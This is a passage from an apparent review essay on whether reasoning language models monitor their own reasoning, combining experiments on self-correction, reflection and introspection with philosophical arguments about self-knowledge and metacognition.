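Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In datasets commonly used to teach models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however", which often introduce corrections. Two datasets of reasoning traces had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, and the blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. Almost none of the traces were about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a general habit of reconsidering its own output.

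Tsui also used the method by which Phan and colleagues derived their critique vector to find a direction in the hidden states of two models that separates errors in the model's reply from errors in the user's message. Moving the hidden state at the end of the error towards the "user's message" side made the models correct errors in their own replies more often. At high strength, Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new reply before making the correction, as if the error had come from a user. Adding "Wait" barely moved the hidden states along this direction, so it works in some other way, perhaps because "Wait" tends to precede corrections in the training data.

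Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation instead. They treat an error as a disturbance in the hidden states that each further step of writing multiplies, and use ρ for the overall growth. If ρ is at least 1, the disturbance doesn't die out, and they claim that the blind spot appears in exactly these cases. A word such as "Wait" is supposed to overcome it if its effect on the hidden states, κ, is large enough:

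κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Petrova and Vejsiu's theory fails on the case it was meant to explain. For two ordinary models with large blind spots, they estimate ρ at 1.22 and 1.31, which makes the threshold negative, and they concede that it is vacuous in this range. To reproduce Tsui's result for "Wait", they use a ρ of 0.95, for which their theory predicts no blind spot. Their proof also derives the inequality in the opposite direction from the one they state. They treat a user's error as arriving in text and a model's error as arising in its hidden states, but in Tsui's experiment both errors arrived as text. Tsui's explanation has better support, because changing the training data did change the behaviour.

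Reasoning models have little or no blind spot for errors in their own replies, according to Tsui, and some did slightly better with these than with errors in a user's message. There are exceptions, such as an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which recovered from 91 per cent of trivial errors in a user's message but 46 per cent of those in its own reply. On the whole, these results fit the view that models re-evaluate content. They don't test whether models monitor themselves, because the models hadn't produced any of the errors, including those in their own replies.

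### Corrections that nobody asked for

Silver and colleagues tested whether models correct injected errors without being prompted. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A different model then altered a detail, for instance changing 1.5 to 15 or "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The first model continued from the altered text as though it were the original.

DeepSeek-R1 recovered almost completely, solving 96 per cent of school-level problems without interference and 89 per cent after an alteration. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 96 to 43 per cent, and the smallest model fell from 88 to 11. Silver and colleagues emphasise that ordinary models can correct themselves more often than researchers had assumed, while Tsui emphasises how often they don't. The results are compatible because even the larger ordinary models missed many alterations.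 Silver's models also had most of the solution left to write, so the error was not a natural stopping point.

DeepSeek-R1's result satisfies a weak version of the condition, because nobody told the model to check. But a model that habitually worked every problem twice would also satisfy it. QwQ's results give some reason to suspect habit. It solved 66 per cent of the school-level problems when it continued its own altered text, but 24 per cent when it continued altered text that a different model had begun. Silver and colleagues examined the continuations and concluded that QwQ's self-questioning style starts only when the preceding text has a familiar style. If so, the style of the text triggered the self-questioning, not the error in it, and the gap is not evidence that QwQ keeps better track of its own work. DeepSeek-R1 showed almost no such gap.

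### What happens just before a "wait"?

If doubt about the current attempt triggers a check, some sign of that doubt should appear in the model just before the check begins. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such a sign in 1,319 traces from a distilled 8-billion-parameter model solving school-level problems. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines and identified reflective steps by phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check". Then they measured entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its next-token probabilities over more options.

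Steps just before a reflective step had an average entropy of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for other steps, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a step that precedes reflection has higher entropy than one that doesn't in about 61 per cent of comparisons. Using the highest entropy within each step instead of the average raises this to about 64 per cent. So the model's choice of words tends to be less certain before it reconsiders, but many checks follow steps with low uncertainty, and many steps with high uncertainty aren't followed by a check.

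Even this modest link may not mean that entropy triggers reflection. Yan and colleagues pooled steps from all the questions, and a hard question could raise both entropy and the amount of reflection without one causing the other. Reflective steps may also occur back to back, so some of the "steps before reflection" may themselves be reflection. The cruder test by d'Aliberti and Ribeiro gave the opposite result in mathematics (Section 2).

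Yan and colleagues also found a direction in the hidden states that separates the start of reflective steps from the start of other steps. A classifier based on this direction predicted whether the final answer would be right, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.85 for two distilled models and 0.56 for QwQ-32B. They conclude that the model's uncertainty is a key trigger of reflection. But they measured the direction at the end of the reasoning, so the result can't show what started a check thousands of words earlier.

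The researchers made the models reflect less by subtracting the direction at the start of each step. On school-level problems, QwQ-32B wrote 32 per cent fewer tokens and lost 0.14 percentage points of accuracy. On harder problems, the distilled 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.8 points, so some of its checks were useful. Adding the direction more than doubled the length of that model's output on the easier problems and raised its accuracy by 0.16 points. If the models had mostly been reflecting in response to mistakes that mattered, suppressing reflection should have lowered the stronger models' accuracy more than it did.

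### When someone else finds the error

A prompt can help a great deal if it comes at the right place. Theron tested four non-reasoning models that hardly ever lowered their stated confidence at their first wrong step. When Theron inserted the warning "Wait, I think Step [number] contains an error" at that step, Phi-4 reached the right answer in 43 per cent of its continuations, compared with 3 per cent without the warning. Llama-3.1-8B went from 13 to 35 per cent. The models could often repair errors they had not flagged themselves once a warning pointed them out.

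The finding of the error was done elsewhere, by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference solution in front of it. Theron worked out how accurate such a source must be for its warnings to pay, using a bare figure of 10 per cent confidence as the warning:

minimum share of warnings that must be correct = loss on sound steps / (gain on wrong steps + loss on sound steps)

For Llama-3.1-8B, a low figure, compared with one of 95 per cent, raised success by 10.2 points after a wrong step and lowered it by 13.0 points after a correct one. For these warnings to do no net harm, at least 56 per cent of them (13.0 / 23.2) had to follow real errors. The threshold was 36 per cent for the Qwen model and 67 per cent for Mistral. Below these thresholds, the models would do better without interruption. An outside prompt can trigger a check, but most of its value depends on first identifying where a check is needed.

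### Is starting the check necessary?

A teacher tells a class that five minutes are left and that everyone should check their answers. One student turns straight to question 7 because she felt unsure while writing it. Another rereads every answer from the top. Neither student started the check, but the first is using information about how her own work went, which is a clear case of self-monitoring.

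The condition would also rule out much of the evidence that people monitor themselves. In experiments on the feeling of knowing, such as Hart's (Section 1), the experimenter's question prompts the judgement, but it still draws on the person's own state.

Someone could defend the condition by pointing out that people have this ability without being asked to use it, and that the experimenter only makes it visible. Tsui's models left obvious errors in place until "Wait" appeared, so perhaps "Wait" made them read their own output as they would any other text, and did not reveal monitoring that was already there. That may well be true of those models, but it is plausible because nothing in their behaviour marked one step as more doubtful than another. If a model re-checked only when told to, but reliably went to the steps where its own computation had been shaky, its lack of initiative would make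 its monitoring less useful but would not show that it had none.

It therefore helps to distinguish starting a check from choosing what to check. Self-monitoring requires the system's own state to influence which steps it checks or what it concludes about them, and that can happen after a prompt, even one that a program supplies automatically. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that a forced second pass raised accuracy from 20 to 35 per cent on the fifth of mathematics attempts with the highest entropy, and from 36 to 42 per cent on the rest. They suggest asking for reconsideration only when the model is unsure. A program that did this would use the model's state to choose which attempts to check, although the model would neither start the check nor need access to the entropy figure.

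### Is it enough?

A habitual check starts inside the model, and so does a check that Yan and colleagues trigger by adding numbers to its hidden states. Neither responds to anything about the attempt, so the condition requires more than an internal cause. Checks that do respond to the attempt are harder cases. In the triangle problem that Chen and colleagues quote (Section 2), DeepSeek-R1 found a contradiction and started again. Nobody asked for the check, and a state of the model triggered it, so the self-initiation condition is met. Yet the content reading fully explains the correction.

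The same difficulty applies to entropy. When a model reads a pupil's half-finished solution to a hard problem, its next-token probabilities will also spread out, because there are several ways to go on. A rise in entropy before a "wait" may therefore reflect the difficulty of the problem at that point, which anyone who took it over would also face. The check counts as self-monitoring only if the state that triggers or directs it carries information about how the model arrived at the step. The student's unease about question 7 carries such information if it comes from having hesitated over the answer. A classmate who read her paper would have no reason to begin with that question unless her hesitation showed in what she wrote.

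## Does checking one's reasoning require thinking about one's own mind?

The student who turns to question 7 because she felt unsure about it is using information about her own thinking, but she needn't be thinking about her thinking. She may have in mind only the question and a sense that her answer is wrong. Philosophers have long argued over whether this is enough to check a piece of reasoning properly, or whether a reasoner must also know what she believes and why. Most of them were writing about people and animals, but their arguments also help with reasoning models because they distinguish several things that "wait, that's wrong" might express.

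### Three judgements behind the same words

When the model in the pencil trace adds 3 and 4 wrongly and then writes "Wait, that's wrong", the words could stand for any of these judgements:

- The sum is not 6.
- This line does not follow from that one.
- I miscounted.

"The sum is not 6" is about numbers, so it belongs to the object level, the level of the task itself. "This line does not follow from that one" is about whether one statement supports another, which is a separate question from whether either is true. "72 pencils" follows from "6 boxes of 12" even though there aren't 6 boxes, and a lucky guess can be true without following from anything. "I miscounted" is about the reasoner, so it belongs to the meta level, where the subject is the process that solves the task.

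The text also cannot show whether "I miscounted" is true. If the model strongly favoured 7 and the program happened to draw 6 (Section 1), the sum is still not 6, but it would be misleading to say that the model miscounted. Telling a miscount from an unlucky draw requires information about how the 6 was produced.

Ambardekar, in *On the Epistemic Value of Reflection*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Philip Pettit that fits the last two judgements. A person can reason about her own attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, as when she asks whether her belief that there's a cat in front of her is justified. Or she can ask whether one proposition is a good reason to believe another, without thinking about herself. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether the second kind of question is enough for checking one's reasoning.

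### The case for self-knowledge

Tyler Burge (1996), in *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge*, gave the best-known argument that checking one's reasoning requires thinking about one's own mind. He limits the claim to critical reasoning, which he describes as "guided by an appreciation, use, and assessment of reasons and reasoning as such". A critical reasoner weighs her reasons as reasons and corrects them when they fall short. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* connects this work with his long-standing interest in how human minds differ from those of other animals.

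According to Burge, a critical reasoner must be able to tell whether she is asserting, denying, supposing or merely considering something. In the pencil trace, for example, "There are 6 boxes" is an assertion, so finding a flaw in it calls for a change of mind, whereas finding a flaw in "I could double one shelf" doesn't, because that is only an idea under consideration. On Burge's view, a reasoner who had no idea which propositions she had committed herself to wouldn't know what to correct.

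Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, lays out the argument step by step. In slightly simplified form it runs:

1. Rational people have an obligation to meet certain standards, such as fitting their beliefs to the evidence.
2. Meeting some of these standards requires reasoning critically about one's own attitudes.
3. Nobody can reason critically about her attitudes without being able to know what they are.
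4. Nobody has an obligation to do the impossible, so rational people can know their own attitudes.

Burge needs a stronger version of the third step, which says that this knowledge doesn't come from observing oneself. Sorgiovanni (2019), in *The Agential Point of View*, explains why. Suppose I conclude, on good grounds, that you ought to give up one of your beliefs. It doesn't follow that you ought to, since I may be wrong about what you believe. But if I conclude that my own belief rests on bad reasoning, I have an immediate reason to reconsider it. Burge thinks this direct connection is part of what makes reasoning critical, and that it would be lost if I knew my own beliefs only the way I know yours.

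He illustrates the point with a juror who realises that the evidence against the defendant is weak but can't shake the belief that the defendant is guilty. The juror then has to work on himself, perhaps by repeatedly imagining the defendant's version of events. Burge says that this isn't critical reasoning, because the juror is managing his belief from the outside. Gertler answers that the problem is how the juror's reasons affect the belief, not how he learned that he holds it. Someone could discover a belief by observing herself and still drop it at once. Sorgiovanni replies that dropping a belief at once is not enough for Burge, who wants a guarantee that the reason for dropping it applies.

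The model that Zhao and colleagues found ignoring its own valid check (Section 2) resembles the stubborn juror. On Burge's account, such a check falls short of critical reasoning, even if its wording is self-critical.

Sydney Shoemaker (1988), in *On Knowing One's Own Mind*, reached a similar conclusion by considering how people revise inconsistent beliefs. Suppose someone believes that it's Monday and that the library opens on Mondays, and then finds the library shut. She can see that these three propositions can't all be true, but she could notice the same inconsistency in the plot of a novel without having any reason to change her mind. Shoemaker argues that to see a problem she has to resolve, she must also be aware that she believes these propositions, or at least has some reason to believe them. Someone who spotted the inconsistency without being aware of her own beliefs would have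 to conclude, absurdly, that the facts themselves were inconsistent.

Fricke (2018), in *Reasoning and Self-Knowledge*, objects that the person at the library only has to notice that there are good reasons to accept each proposition and that one of them must be false. Noticing this is enough to send her looking for a calendar, and it concerns the evidence, not her beliefs. Fricke adds that an inconsistency may be a problem for me only if I believe the propositions involved, but it doesn't follow that I must know I believe them to recognise the problem. Similarly, a figure is a circle only if all its points are equally far from the centre, yet a child can recognise a circle without knowing this.

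Ordinary changes of mind seem to support Fricke. If I think the key is in the drawer, then look and don't find it, I stop believing it is there. I can work out afterwards that I had been wrong, but I didn't have to think so to change my mind. Shoemaker later conceded that some revision happens automatically, and restricted his claim to cases that call for investigation, such as collecting data or running experiments. Fricke accepts that scientists keep track of what they assume and what they have found, but points out that they do so in notes and publications. Anyone can read those, so the knowledge they contain isn't the special kind that each person has of her own mind.

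### Checking without looking inward

In reply to Burge, Christopher Peacocke (1996) distinguished critical reasoning about oneself from critical reasoning about the world, in which a thinker asks whether some contents support others without ascribing any attitude to herself. For example, a juror can ask whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict without thinking "I believe he's guilty." In asking this, the juror treats the evidence as a reason and holds the verdict to a standard. If the answer is no, the juror will usually stop believing the defendant is guilty.

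Burge's defenders can say that the juror must still apply the result to the right belief. The question is whether this takes self-knowledge or is simply how belief works. The case of the key suggests that, for short pieces of reasoning, it is how belief works. Burge's point has more force in a long proof, where a reasoner has to keep track of what she has established and what she has only supposed. But a written proof marks the difference with words like "suppose", which someone other than the author can also follow.

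Peacocke also questioned the order of explanation. We may be entitled to make claims about our own attitudes because critical reasoning depends on those claims, or the claims may be able to support critical reasoning only because we are already entitled to make them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*). If the second is right, Burge has shown that self-knowledge is important but has not explained where it comes from.

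Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people can say what they believe by thinking about the world rather than searching their own minds. If someone asks me whether I believe there will be a third world war, I think about world affairs and answer whether there will be one. Philosophers disagree about why this procedure gives people knowledge of their own minds, but few doubt that people use it. A model could likewise write "I think the answer is 84" after working out the number of pencils, without examining any state of its own.

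Evans's procedure works for current beliefs. I can't use it to find out whether I miscounted, because thinking about the boxes gives me only the number 7, and I also need to know that I previously put 6. In the pencil trace, that information is on the page. A model can combine "the sum is 7" with "the text in my turn gives 6" and write "I miscounted", just as a teacher uses the name on the homework to conclude which pupil miscounted. The judgement is about the model itself but can rest entirely on rereading, so the words "I miscounted" don't settle whether any monitoring took place.

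### Is reflection necessary, or even reliable?

Hilary Kornblith argued in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers have greatly overrated reflection. One of his arguments is a regress. Suppose a belief is justified only if, after considering it, I believe that I hold it for good reasons. This second belief must be justified too, or it couldn't help justify the first. So I need a third belief about the second, a fourth about the third, and so on without end.

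In the review *On Reflection, by Hilary Kornblith*, Chudnoff (2015) grants that the argument defeats this requirement but thinks a weaker one survives. Perhaps I only need to *have* a good reason to think that my belief is well founded, even if I never have that thought. If I believe there's a hand in front of me because I see one, the fact that I believe it for that reason may itself be a good reason to think my belief is well founded. I don't have to form a second belief, so no regress starts.

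The paper *Expressivism, Self-Knowledge, and Critical Rationality* makes a similar argument against Burge. If judgements about our attitudes keep those attitudes rational, something must keep the judgements rational too. Either they need supervision in turn, and so on, or they can be rational without it, in which case rationality doesn't always require supervision. This is a good argument against making supervision a condition of all rationality. But it doesn't show that supervision is useless, since a newspaper benefits from a proofreader even if nobody checks the proofreader's work.

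The same paper raises an objection from the philosopher David Owens. If I'm already aware of good reasons for a belief, Owens thinks the further judgement that they are good reasons is "an idle wheel". That may well be so when the reasoning has gone right, but in the pencil trace the reasons for "72" were bad, and the model needed to judge how good they were.

Kornblith's other argument is empirical. He claims that reflection can improve our beliefs only if we can reliably identify our reasons for holding them, and that psychology shows we often can't. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), people choosing between stockings picked the ones at the right-hand end of the display about four times as often as those at the left-hand end, but they explained their choices by the knit, the weave or the workmanship. Reflecting on the choice would presumably have made them more confident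 in a reason that had nothing to do with it.

Ambardekar replies that reflection does not require introspection. A juror can ask whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict without knowing what first convinced her, which might have been something irrelevant like the defendant's haircut. Ambardekar adds that people often reflect together, by asking each other for reasons, whereas Kornblith's evidence concerns people reflecting alone. Tweedt (2015), in *Hilary Kornblith, On Reflection*, finds it ironic that Kornblith's book is itself an exercise in reflecting on our beliefs. If the book persuades readers to hold better beliefs, they have some reason to think that reflection works.

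Ambardekar's reply is convincing, but it defends checking by separating it from knowledge of one's own mind, so it helps Peacocke more than Burge. The reply also applies to language models. Poor self-reports, such as the high confidence of Theron's models at their first wrong step, don't show that a model can't check the arithmetic on the page.

### Taking one thing to support another

Paul Boghossian's taking condition concerns drawing a conclusion in the first place. It holds that a person infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it for that reason. In *Reasoning and Reflection*, a reply to Kornblith, Boghossian (2016) describes a habitually depressed person who thinks "I am having so much fun" and is always led to think "But there is so much suffering in the world." The content of the first thought brings on the second, yet this isn't reasoning. The lack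 of support between the thoughts can't be why, because people who reason badly are still reasoning. Boghossian's explanation is that the depressed person doesn't *take* the first thought to support the second.

If that's right, every inference includes a judgement like "this line follows from that one", so reasoning already involves a rudimentary form of checking. But the condition may lead to a regress, which Lewis Carroll made famous in an 1895 dialogue. Suppose a child reasons from "one shelf has 3 boxes and the other has 4" to "there are 7 boxes".

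1. By the taking condition, she must take the premise about the shelves to support the conclusion.
2. If this taking is a belief that serves as a further premise, she now has two premises.
3. She must then take both premises together to support the conclusion, which gives her a third premise, and so on. She never gets to 7.

Boghossian avoids the problem by denying that the taking serves as a premise. It could be a background condition that makes the inference possible, or a tacit belief that guides it. He compares this to someone who has learned the rules for working a lift and now presses the right buttons while thinking about other things. The rules still guide her, and she can try to recall them if something goes wrong. He admits that he can't say much about how tacit guidance works, so the idea is hard to test.

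Kornblith thinks reasoning needs no such extra element. His example is the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest. If the same walker passes every day without disturbing the nest, the plover stops pretending for her, but it starts again when a stranger takes the path. To Kornblith, this flexible use of information is reasoning. Boghossian sees only a more complicated built-in rule, and points out that an alarm system also moves between informational states according to their content. He thinks the difference between such behavior and reasoning matters because we hold people responsible for how they reason, but we don't hold plovers or alarms responsible for what they do.

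Siegel's *Inference without Reckoning* argues against the taking condition using everyday cases. You stand in line at the post office, listen to the clerk deal with a customer, and form the view that she is kind. You are responding to her tone, her expression and the way she handles the packages, but you couldn't say so if asked. Siegel argues that this is an inference, because your conclusion is only as good as the cues behind it. Yet you aren't aware of what you are responding to or why.

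### A feeling about the step

In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea looks for a position between Kornblith and Boghossian. He agrees with Boghossian that something is missing when a thought merely pops up, but doubts that the missing element is a belief about one's reasoning. He proposes a feeling of reliability, a signal that accompanies the step from premises to conclusion and roughly tracks how dependable that kind of step has been.

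If a card that is green at the top must be red at the bottom, and this card is green at the top, then it's red at the bottom. If a card that is blue at the top must be yellow at the bottom, and this card isn't yellow at the bottom, then it isn't blue at the top. Both inferences are valid, but most people make the second less easily. Shea suggests that the second comes with a weaker feeling of reliability, which makes a person less confident in the conclusion and more likely to stop and think. Experience adjusts this feeling, for instance when a habit of inference keeps leading to contradictions or to puzzled looks from other people.

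A person can have this feeling without the concept of reliability, belief or inference. Shea still argues that it is a metarepresentation, meaning a representation of another representation or, in his broader usage, of a mental process. Its content is roughly "this transition is reliable", which can be true or false. Shea bases this interpretation on what the feeling correlates with and how the thinker uses it. The proposal also avoids Boghossian's regress, because the feeling only has to be fairly reliable in fact and doesn't have to be checked.

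The evidence for the proposal is indirect. Psychologists have measured people's confidence in what they saw, what they remember and what they concluded, and Shea extends these findings to the steps between thoughts. Feelings of confidence also go wrong in predictable ways. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents because that answer comes to mind so easily, and they never work out that it costs 5 cents.

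If Shea is right, monitoring one's own reasoning doesn't require thinking about one's own mind in words or concepts. Leaving aside whether a reasoning model feels anything, evidence of such monitoring would be a signal that tracks how reliable its steps are and influences what it does next. Neither the signals that probes detect (Section 3) nor the rise in entropy before reflective steps (Section 5) clearly qualifies, because both may instead reflect the difficulty of the problem.

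When I follow someone else's argument, I take the steps myself, so an awkward step in her argument feels awkward to me. That feeling monitors my own thinking, but I use it to judge her text. So even a signal that fits Shea's description wouldn't show that a model was tracking how it had produced an earlier line.

None of these philosophers wrote about the three judgements in the pencil trace. Applied to them, and on the assumption that the reasoning is the reasoner's own, their views suggest the following answers to whether each counts as self-monitoring:

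| View | "The sum is not 6" | "This line does not follow from that one" | "I miscounted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burge | No | Only if she also knows that she accepts the lines | Yes, unless she knows it merely by observing herself |
| Shoemaker | No | Only if she is aware of believing the lines | Yes |
| Peacocke | No | No, though it is critical reasoning | Yes |
| Kornblith | No | Reflection on reasons, with no special authority | Yes, but such judgements are often unreliable |
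| Boghossian | No | Yes, in the thin sense that she assesses her own inference | Yes |
| Shea | Yes, if a feeling about her own step prompted it | Yes, if a feeling about her own step prompted it | Yes, and it requires concepts of her own mind |

Most of these philosophers classify a judgement by what it is about. Shea also considers what prompted it, so on this view a remark about a sum could be the product of self-monitoring.

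### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

In some cases a reasoner does seem to have to think about herself. Philosophers often discuss a pilot who works out whether she can reach an airport two and a half hours away. She has 120 litres of fuel and the engine burns 40 litres an hour, so she can fly for three hours. Then she notices that she has climbed to an altitude where thin air can impair people's thinking without their realising it.

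The fuel figures haven't changed, and 120 divided by 40 is still 3, but she now has a reason to doubt that she calculated properly. What she learned isn't evidence about the fuel, and it doesn't show that any line in her calculation fails to follow from another. Philosophers call it higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has assessed her other evidence.

They disagree about what she should do. Many say she should become less confident, since people in her condition often get such sums wrong. Others say if she did the sum correctly, the figures support her conclusion as strongly as ever, and doubting it would mean ignoring good evidence. Both sides accept that the altitude is evidence about her reasoning, not about the amount of fuel.

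The pilot can't settle her doubt by redoing the calculation, because she would be using the same possibly impaired mind. If she radios the figures to a controller on the ground, he can divide 120 by 40 and trust the result. He may also distrust her result if he knows how high she is, but he can do that by thinking about a pilot. She has to connect the altitude with a calculation she recognises as her own, because hearing that a different pilot was short of oxygen would give her no reason to doubt it.

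The pilot thinks "I may have miscounted" without being prompted by an error in the text. That makes her thought a more promising sign of self-monitoring than "I miscounted", which a reader can infer from a visible slip. It isn't proof, because an airline could tell its pilots to have the ground check every calculation made above a certain height, and a pilot following that rule would request the check without doubting herself. To test for self-monitoring in a model, experimenters can try giving it reason to doubt its reliability while leaving the problem unchanged (Section 10).

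### Thoughts put into words

People who want to check a difficult argument often write it down. Andy Clark argued in *Magic Words* (1998) that putting a thought into a sentence makes it a stable object, which the thinker can return to, compare with other thoughts and criticise. José Luis Bermúdez made a stronger claim in *Thinking without Words* (2003), that a creature can think about its own thoughts only if it has a language to express them in, because a thought needs some vehicle that the thinker can consciously consider. This doesn't contradict Shea, because the feeling of reliability he describes isn't a thought about a thought in Bermúdez's sense.

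Reasoning models seem ideal for this view, because their written steps can all be inspected. The text can also show much of what Burge thought a reasoner had to know about her own mind, such as whether she is asserting something or only trying it out. But anyone can read the text. When I silently put a thought into words, I usually know what I meant and whether I believed it. Inspecting its own trace gives a model no such advantage over another reader with the same abilities, because a line affects the model in the same way whoever wrote it (Section 1).

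A defender of Clark could reply that a trace is more than a record, because the later steps depend on it, just as someone doing long division on paper depends on the digits she has already written. On this view, the writing is part of the thinking, so a model that checks its trace is checking its own reasoning. That seems right, but checking one's own reasoning isn't enough for self-monitoring. Suppose a student finds an unsigned page of sums in a library book, corrects "3 + 4 = 6", and only later recognises her own handwriting. She corrected her own reasoning, but she wasn't monitoring herself when she did it.

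Rereading a trace also gives a model access only to the thoughts it wrote down. A model that computes behind a string of dots (Section 1) can't recover that computation by rereading the dots. Even an ordinary trace contains the 6 that the program drew and not the 7 that the model rated more probable, so the model can't notice the difference by reading what it wrote.

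## Does self-monitoring need a monitor separate from the reasoning?

Rereading the text won't show the model that it favoured 7, but a process that used the earlier hidden state could still detect the mismatch (Section 1). However, the same network writes the text and judges it, so whatever caused a mistake may also make the network a poor judge of it. The pilot short of oxygen has the same problem when she redoes her sum.

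### Two levels

In Nelson and Narens's 1990 scheme (Section 1), monitoring carries information about accuracy from the object level up to the meta level, and control sends adjustments back down (Cacioli, *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, 2026). In the pencil trace, the object level adds 3 and 4. A meta level would receive some sign that the sum might be wrong and send back an instruction to redo it.

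Monitoring and control can occur separately. A student who suspects an answer is wrong but hands it in anyway is monitoring without control, and one who rereads every answer, however confident she is in it, is using control without monitoring. Cacioli looked for such patterns in 20 language models by asking them, after each answer, to keep or withdraw it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by 39 percentage points on average. Four Gemini models and a Qwen reasoning model kept nearly everything. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew over 90 per cent of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. Cacioli calls keeping everything "consistent with monitoring without control", but it is equally consistent with no monitoring.

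AI researchers have a parallel idea in metareasoning, in which a program reasons about which computations to carry out. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1991) treated each computation as an action with a price:

value of a computation = expected gain from a better decision − cost of the time it takes

Suppose a chess program is about to play a move but could first examine a rival move more deeply. If the rival has a 20 per cent chance of turning out better by half a pawn, and the time is worth 0.05 pawns, the expected net gain is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.05 pawns, so the program should examine the rival. At a 5 per cent chance, the expected net gain is negative, and the program should move at once. Michael Cox's 2005 review of metacognition in computing discusses work of this kind alongside programs that diagnose their own reasoning failures.

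A metareasoner chooses which computations to run, so it needs to estimate what they are likely to achieve. That estimate is information about itself as well as about the problem it is solving. But it can choose well without ever detecting its own mistakes, and the source of its evidence matters for detecting them.

### What evidence does the judgement use?

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three accounts of how people judge their own choices. In the standard case, a person judges whether a pattern is moving left or right. The true direction d is 1 for right and −1 for left. Because perception is noisy, the person's evidence, X_act, varies around d with standard deviation σ. She answers "right" (a = 1) if X_act is above zero and "left" (a = −1) otherwise. Her confidence z is the probability, given her evidence, that a equals d.

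In the first-order account, confidence uses the same evidence that fixed the choice. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule, which turns evidence into probabilities, gives

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X_act/σ²))

This is above one half whenever X_act is positive, which is exactly when she answers "right". When X_act is negative, "left" has the higher probability, and she answers "left". Her confidence in whichever answer she gave is therefore

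z = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X_act|/σ²)) ≥ ½

With σ = 1 and X_act = 0.3, she answers "right" with a confidence of 0.65. Weaker evidence would bring her confidence closer to 0.5 but never below it. She can be unsure, but she can't conclude that she erred, because she would have given the other answer if her evidence had favoured it.

In the post-decisional account, confidence also depends on evidence that arrives after the choice, so X_conf = X_act + X_new. If X_new is −1 in the example, X_conf is −0.7 and the probability that "right" was correct falls to 0.20, so she now thinks she made a mistake.

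In the second-order account, a partly separate signal judges the choice. X_act and X_conf both vary around d, with noise σ_act and σ_conf, and a number ρ measures how closely their noise is correlated. The judging process has X_conf and knows which answer was given, but it doesn't have X_act, so it has to work out what the choice reveals:

P(d given X_conf and a) ∝ P(d given X_conf) × P(a given X_conf and d)

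Suppose both noise levels are 1, ρ is 0.6, the answer was "right" and X_conf is −1. On its own, X_conf gives "right" a probability of only 0.12. The system's choice of "right" raises this to 0.34, because the choice drew on evidence that the judging process hasn't seen. The probability is still below one half, so the system detects an error.

| Account | What confidence is based on | Can the system conclude that it erred? | Does the choice itself affect confidence? |
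|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | The evidence that fixed the choice | No | No |
| Post-decisional | That evidence plus later evidence | Yes | No |
| Second-order | A partly separate signal, and the choice | Yes | Yes |

Two experiments on people support the prediction in the last column. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports that participants judged their own accuracy better when they had information about the action they had taken.

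In Fleming and Daw's model, the signal behind the action (X_act) and the signal behind confidence (X_conf) don't have to be in different places. X_conf may come from a parallel pathway in the brain, from the same neural activity at a later moment, or from a noisy reading of X_act. But as the correlation between the two signals' noise (ρ) approaches 1 and their noise levels become equal, the second-order model reduces to the first-order one, and the system can no longer detect its errors.

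### Sampling errors and best-guess errors

The proof that confidence stays above one half assumes that the choice follows the evidence, but tokens sampled at random from a language model often don't. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 6 a probability of 0.1 after "3 + 4 =", and the sampler draws 6, the model could detect this sampling error while computing the next token, without any new evidence.

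A best-guess error is a wrong digit to which the model gives the highest probability. Comparing the text with the hidden state would miss it, because the two agree (Section 4). If the program happens to draw the right digit instead, the comparison will flag it.

In a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps with two possible digits each, a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the right digit in 900 steps and to the wrong digit in the other 100. If the model samples its digits, it will on average make 90 errors by picking the less likely digit and 90 by picking a likelier digit that is wrong. It will also pick the right digit 10 times when it rated that digit less likely. Such a comparison would flag the first 90 errors and those 10 right answers, so it would catch half the errors with 10 false alarms. With greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, the model would make only 100 errors,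 but the comparison would catch none of them.

This argument concerns what such a comparison could achieve and doesn't show that any model makes one. The best evidence that some models do comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers placed an out-of-place word, "bread", at the start of a model's reply, and in the next turn the model said it was an accident. When they also added numbers representing "bread" to the model's hidden states from before the reply, it accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same both times, so the model's answer depended on its earlier hidden states. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. However, the experiment tests what a model says about a word afterwards, and a reasoning model might not use the same comparison to correct a sum.

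Sampling errors matter in mathematics. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) identified single tokens after which a model's chance of solving a problem drops. When the researchers deleted the first such token from a failed trace and let the model continue from just before it, much of the lost performance returned. Some failures therefore begin with a token that the model often wouldn't sample again. In one trace the model recovered without help after writing "But wait", but a contradiction in the text could have prompted this as easily as a mismatch between the text and the model's hidden states.

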